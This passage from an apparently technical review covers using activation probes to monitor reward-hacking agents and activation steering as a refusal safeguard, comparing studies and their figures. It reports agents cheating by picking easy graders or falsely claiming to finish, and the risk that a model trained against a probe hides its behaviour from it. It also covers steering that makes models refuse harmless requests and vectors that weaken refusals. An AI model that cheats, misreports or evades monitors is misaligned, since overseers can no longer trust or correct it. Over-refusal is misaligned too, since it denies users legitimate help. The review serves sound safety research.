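Many researchers had considered neurons unsuitable as detectors because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated subjects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This makes neurons easier to interpret, but a detector also has to remain inactive on unrelated text. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Although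 its contribution is the same in both cases, it would be useless for detecting questions about password cracking.

### Reading an agent's signal in context

An agent can cheat only when its situation allows it, so the same internal signal may precede a harmful action in some situations but not others. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested whether a monitor should take the situation into account. They fine-tuned agents on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking data and put them in a text game with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished.

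At each step, the researchers used information from the agent's reasoning to predict whether its next action would be bad. The inputs were an activation score for reward hacking, the model's uncertainty about its next word (entropy), and facts about the situation, such as the previous action and whether a shortcut was available. They measured success by average precision, which for a random ranking equals the share of bad actions.

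For Qwen, the activation score alone improved on a random ranking by only 0.020, compared with 0.102 for uncertainty alone and 0.164 for all the internal signals combined with the context. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high activation score indicates a tendency that leads to risky action only in some situations.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from those numbers, because "bad actions" included invalid and unhelpful moves as well as cheating. Uncertainty should help predict clumsy moves, but there is no particular reason to expect a signal for reward hacking to do so. For explicit cheating, the activation score alone gained 0.109, and adding everything else raised the gain only to 0.111. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 68% of the cheating with the activation score alone and 60% with the full combination. There were only 184 cheating actions, so small differences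 mean little.

A comparison between the agents supports the argument better. The agent trained only on reward-hacking data had the highest average activation score, but the one trained on an even mixture cheated far more often, in 45% of cases. An operator who ranked these two agents by average activation score would have rated the one that cheated less as the greater risk. In a case like SEAM's hot tub, where the danger comes from combining two facts, the monitor would also need information about what the agent is about to do.

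### Training a model against its own probe

Penalising a model during training whenever a good probe detects harm could spoil the probe as a monitor without making the model safer. The model can lower the penalty just as much by representing the harmful behaviour in a form the probe no longer detects as by stopping the behaviour.

The main monitoring studies leave this open, because Kramár, Cunningham, McKenzie and their colleagues trained probes on models that stayed fixed. Other experiments give indirect evidence that training can change such signals. In Cao and colleagues' study, fine-tuning weakened a harm probe at the last template token, although the training did not target the probe. HARC targeted internal signals directly, but it raised them on harmful prompts, whereas a penalty would lower them.

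A direct test would be to penalise the probe's score during training, then measure the harmful behaviour and train a fresh probe on the resulting model. If the behaviour persists and only the fresh probe detects it, the model has changed its representation. If it persists but neither probe detects it, the signal may have become too weak or complicated for the probes to read.

Goodfire suggests using probes more cautiously in training, to pause runs in which a model is cheating and to find and fix the tasks that encourage it. Fixing a task removes the reward for cheating, including cheating that the probe would have missed. Just discarding the flagged runs would be riskier, because undetected cheating would still be rewarded, and training would gradually reinforce the kinds that the probe can't detect.

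## Steering as a safety control

Unlike a monitor, which can detect harm but does not change the model, steering changes the model's activations. A developer might therefore try to make a model safer without retraining by strengthening its danger or refusal signal. In the fear experiment, however, the added signal led the model to rate more buildings unsafe without making it better at identifying the unsafe ones. Refusal steering would have the same flaw if it made a model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike.

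### Eleven directions, one trade-off

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared eleven kinds of request that a model should decline. Some are harmful, such as requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others are harmless, but the model can't properly fulfil them because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities it lacks or treat it as a person. For each kind, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations, just before the reply, between 32 prompts of that kind and 32 harmless ones.

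In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was slightly negative, between incomplete requests and the XSTest prompts, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime. Directions computed from fresh samples of a single category had an average similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

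The researchers then steered three models along each direction. Their test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. The table gives the range over the eleven directions.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92–100% | 93–100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65–100% | 70–100% |
| Qwen-7B | 50–97% | 47–100% |

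The direction for incomplete requests produced the lowest refusal rate in nearly every range. Every other direction made all three models refuse at least 85% of both kinds of prompt. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all work like a single control knob for refusal.

At these strengths, though, the models refuse almost everything, so any two effective directions would look the same. Weaker steering is more informative. The researchers also built directions for Gemma from SAE features and tried them at three strengths:

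| Direction | Harmful / harmless refused at strength 10 | At strength 30 | At strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 66% / 49% | 89% / 70% | 100% / 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 62% / 47% | 77% / 49% | 100% / 95% |
| Unsupported requests | 54% / 52% | 58% / 56% | 71% / 65% |

Mild steering along the two safety-related directions raised refusals of harmful prompts much more than refusals of harmless ones, but most of that difference disappeared at the highest strength. The two directions also differ more at the middle strength than they appear to in the knob comparison. The corresponding results for ordinary difference-in-means directions are harder to use because, in Llama, they start from refusal rates of 44% and 26%, when both should be 50% by the design of the test set.

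### The stated reason for refusing

The choice of steering direction most clearly affected the wording of the replies. One model was steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. All of Gemma's replies under this direction cited the model's own limits, while 76% of its replies under the direction for incomplete requests treated the harmful request as unclear. A language model classified these replies, 25 for each direction.

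The effect was weaker in the other models. When Llama was steered along the direction for treating the model as a person, its most common replies were ordinary safety refusals (48%). When Qwen was steered along the incomplete-request direction, 60% of its replies weren't refusals, although it had refused the same prompts without steering. Son and colleagues also steered models along their knowledge and safety directions. Both directions generally made the models refuse more questions they would otherwise answer, with the largest effect in Llama and the smallest in Gemma. The direction also affected the reason the models gave for refusing.

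### A shared core of features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues scored each SAE feature by

Δ = share of refused harmful prompts that activate it − share of answered harmless prompts that activate it

Averaging the directions of the ten highest-scoring features for a category was enough to steer refusal. Random sets of ten features had much weaker effects. The researchers propose that the categories share a core of refusal features and add others specific to a style or subject.

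Two steering directions could both make a model refuse but lead it to give different explanations. For example, suppose refusal depends on three features: one shared by both directions, one specific to safety and one specific to unclear requests. The model refuses when the three feature values add up to more than 3. The safety direction is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for unclear requests is (1, 0, 1), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding three times either direction to a harmless prompt at (0, 0, 0) brings the total to 6, so the model refuses in both cases. Both additions raise the shared feature, but the first also raises the safety feature and the second raises the feature for unclear requests.

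The size of the shared core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each category and found that about 890 appeared on all eleven lists at Gemma's layer 20. Some of these may be unused features, because a feature that fires on neither set of prompts has a Δ of exactly zero. If fewer than 1,000 features have a positive Δ, features tied at zero fill the rest of each list, and if ties are always sorted in the same order, the same unused features would appear on all eleven. The steering results are better evidence for a shared core than this count.

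### What removing the safety direction leaves

The example also shows why ablation affects requests less uniformly than steering does. Ablating the safety direction moves a harmful request from (4, 4, 0) to (0, 0, 0), so the model answers it. An unclear request moves from (4, 0, 4) to (2, −2, 4), which totals 4, so the model still refuses.

Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma and tested it on 47 prompts per category that it had previously refused. Gemma now refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety-related category, but it still refused 34% to 45% in the four categories of incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests, so something else evidently contributes to those refusals. In the same four categories, Llama refused 11% to 49% and Qwen refused 15% to 47%, but the researchers had chosen the prompts based on Gemma's refusals, so the other two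 models may not have refused them all before the removal. Llama also kept refusing 43% of one set of safety prompts.

The paper also tested whether one direction could remove every kind of refusal. Directions from single categories mostly failed in Gemma, where the best removed 14% of refusals. The paper reports that a direction made from a mixture of all eleven categories removed 70% to 87%, depending on the model, and takes this as a sign of the shared core, but its detailed results don't support that description. The 87%, for Qwen, came from a direction made from one safety dataset, and the figures for Gemma and Llama are the best of five runs with prompts filtered for short questions and clear refusals. A plain mixture with three prompts from each category removed only 35% to 46% on average. The choice of prompts seems to matter at least as much as the mixing.

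### The cost of holding a refusal feature high

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried the simplest form of SAE steering in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked at the features active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to write a petrol bomb manual, picked the one that most reliably increased refusals, and held it at a fixed high value. The table gives refusal rates on the WildGuard prompts and accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The values of d′ and c are calculated from the two refusal rates.

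| Condition | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | MMLU | GSM8K | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 1.3 | −1.1 |

Holding the feature high made Phi-3 refuse far more unsafe prompts, but mainly by making it readier to refuse any prompt. It became slightly worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Its benchmark scores also fell, which is more surprising because it never refused a benchmark question. O'Brien and colleagues added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that error doesn't explain the drop. The feature, or the unusual activations that result from fixing it at one value, must interfere with computations unrelated to refusal.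 The damage grew very quickly, with GSM8K accuracy halving as the fixed value rose from 10 to 12.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Most later methods try to avoid these costs by steering only some prompts. The basic rule for conditional steering is

h′ = h + g λ r

where r is a refusal vector, λ is its strength, and g is 1 if a detector fires on the prompt and 0 otherwise. If the detector stays silent, the model behaves exactly as before.

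This makes the detector's errors the system's errors. Suppose the detector fires on a share H of harmful prompts and F of harmless ones, and steering always causes a refusal. Let R and O be the shares of the remaining harmful and harmless prompts that the model refuses anyway. Then

harmful prompts refused = H + (1 − H)R

harmless prompts refused = F + (1 − F)O

Changing the refusal vector cannot bring over-refusal below F, the share of harmless prompts the detector flags. The benefit depends on which harmful prompts the detector catches, because flagging prompts the model would have refused anyway does not increase refusals. If the detector catches 80% of harmful prompts (H = 0.8), the system refuses 95% of harmful prompts when the model refuses three-quarters of those the detector misses, but only 80% when the model answers them all.

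*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared several conditional steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. CAST (2024) applies steering when an activation at one layer passes a threshold. SafeSwitch uses a safety probe, and AdaSteer varies the steering strength according to the prompt's harm and refusal signals. The harmful prompts come from JailbreakBench. Each table cell gives the result for Llama, then for Qwen.

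| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93%, 95% | 93.6%, 96.8% | 74.6%, 82.9% |
| CAST | 100%, 100% | 87.6%, 93.2% | 0.4%, 1.1% |
| AdaSteer | 96%, 71% | 94.4%, 90.4% | 71.8%, 7.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 100%, 100% | 78.8%, 74.4% | 73.8%, 82.1% |
| ALTSTEER | 92%, 93% | 93.6%, 95.2% | 74.3%, 83.2% |

CAST severely reduces the models' accuracy in mathematics because its detector treats many mathematics questions as harmful. It causes little over-refusal on XSTest, so a developer who checked only a standard over-refusal test would have missed the problem. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, also found that accuracy on GSM8K fell to zero under CAST in three models. Both groups were testing CAST as a rival to their own method, and it might not fail this way if its threshold were set with mathematics among the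 harmless examples. SafeSwitch preserves accuracy in mathematics but causes models to refuse many harmless prompts that sound alarming. Harm probes have the same problems with unfamiliar data and alarming vocabulary.

Kwon and colleagues also found that Latent Guard's score misses many harmful prompts when used as a trigger. ALTSTEER's own detector averages the activation's cosine similarity with a refusal direction over all layers, and fires if the average is above zero. In Llama, it caught 76.5% of harmful prompts, and its published precision and accuracy imply that it fired on about 2% of harmless ones.

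Such a detector measures whether the model is already inclined to refuse. The persona prompts in the HARC analysis had a strong harm signal but a weak refusal signal, so ALTSTEER would probably miss requests like those. This may be why ALTSTEER has so little effect on harmless prompts but doesn't increase refusals in Llama.

The method is mainly meant to make refusals more helpful. It first adds a refusal vector, then gradually shifts to one that favours explanations and safe alternatives. The share of Llama's replies to harmful requests that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, but the share of those alternatives that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18%. Unsafe alternatives therefore went from about 2% to 13% of all replies to harmful requests, which is a real drawback for a safety method.

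### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

AlphaSteer replaces the on-off detector with a matrix Δ that computes a different steering vector for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. They first find directions along which activations from harmless prompts are close to zero, then make Δ act only on the components of h along those directions.

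Suppose activations have three dimensions. Harmless prompts give activations such as (4, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), always with a zero in third place, while a harmful prompt gives (3, 2, 2). If Δ ignores the first two numbers and multiplies the refusal vector r by half the third, harmless prompts get no steering and the harmful prompt gets exactly r. Real activations don't contain such exact zeros, so AlphaSteer treats the directions in which harmless prompts have the least activity as if they had none. An unfamiliar harmless prompt, such as (2, 2, 1), would still get half of r. AlphaSteer therefore still depends on detecting harm, though its errors can be partial.

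The researchers tested it on harmful questions disguised in seven ways. They compared it with the same refusal vector applied to every prompt.

| Model | Steering | Disguised attacks resisted | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Every prompt | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
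| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Every prompt | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Every prompt | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

These are the best results here for steering as a safeguard, and they show that the trade-off can be avoided when the steering strength depends on the prompt. But all the disguised prompts were harmful and none of the harmless ones were disguised, so AlphaSteer could have got similar scores by responding to the disguises. Latent Guard did worst when harmful and harmless requests had the same wrapping, so AlphaSteer should be tested that way too. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether AlphaSteer works on reasoning models or larger models.

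### Changing the vector or the weights

*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) still steers every prompt, but first adjusts the refusal vector by gradient descent. The adjustment aims to keep the original vector's effect on later activations for harmful prompts, while leaving those activations unchanged for harmless ones.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector cut the share of harmful requests answered from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full answers to harmless prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. With the adjusted vector, the model fully answered 61.3% of the harmless prompts but also 27.5% of the harmful ones, losing most of the safety gain.

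If partial help with a harmless prompt counts as an answer, d′ is 2.1 without steering, 2.3 with the original vector and 2.2 with the adjusted one. The three differ mainly in criterion (0.6, 0.1 and 0.5), so the adjustment may have done little more than weaken the steering. If only full answers count, d′ is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, a small improvement. Aravindan and colleagues compared the two vectors at a single strength. Testing the adjusted vector against a weaker dose of the original would help show whether the adjustment did more than weaken the steering.

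*Steer2Edit* (2026) edits individual components of the model instead of adding a vector to its activations. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, stronger steering raised an average safety score from 49.9% to 80.1%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts in a hard subset of OR-Bench from 60.1% to 76.0%. The edited model scored 88.1% on safety and still refused 66.4% of the harmless prompts, which was a better trade-off than steering achieved at any of the five strengths.

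### Strengths, controls and side effects

The steering strengths in these studies can't be compared directly. Joad and colleagues used 100 for Gemma, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama, because activations differ in size between models and layers. The fear experiment used a more meaningful unit, half the average difference in activations between frightening and neutral scenes. A developer also has to find the strength at which the model's abilities start to fail. In Phi-3, this was very close to the strength that improved safety.

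Comparisons with random controls give mixed support for steering. The fear direction in the building test and the command feature in Gemma-2-2B had much larger effects than random ones, but in the clinical study a random direction did about as well as the chosen vector at low strength. Studies of the newer refusal methods mostly compare them with other steering methods. Those comparisons can show which method works best, but they don't separate the effect of the refusal signal from the effect of disturbing the model.

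Steering for an unrelated purpose can also weaken refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that a vector meant to make Llama-3-8B more compliant lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 86% to 30%. A vector for producing JSON, a data format, also lowered refusals, but by less. Aravindan and colleagues found that a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or shutdown, raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 28.7% to 45.0%. A developer who combines several vectors would therefore need to test them together.

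Steering can also reduce over-refusal, with a similar risk. According to *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), models steered this way still refused most ordinary harmful requests, but refused far less often under adversarial attacks. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can also weaken its danger or refusal signal.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) finds that a steering strength calibrated on single-turn chat doesn't carry over to agents, so a safeguard tested in one setting can be far too strong or too weak in the other. A developer would need to recalibrate the strength on agent tasks and check both whether the steered agent refuses harmful requests and whether it stops before hazardous actions.
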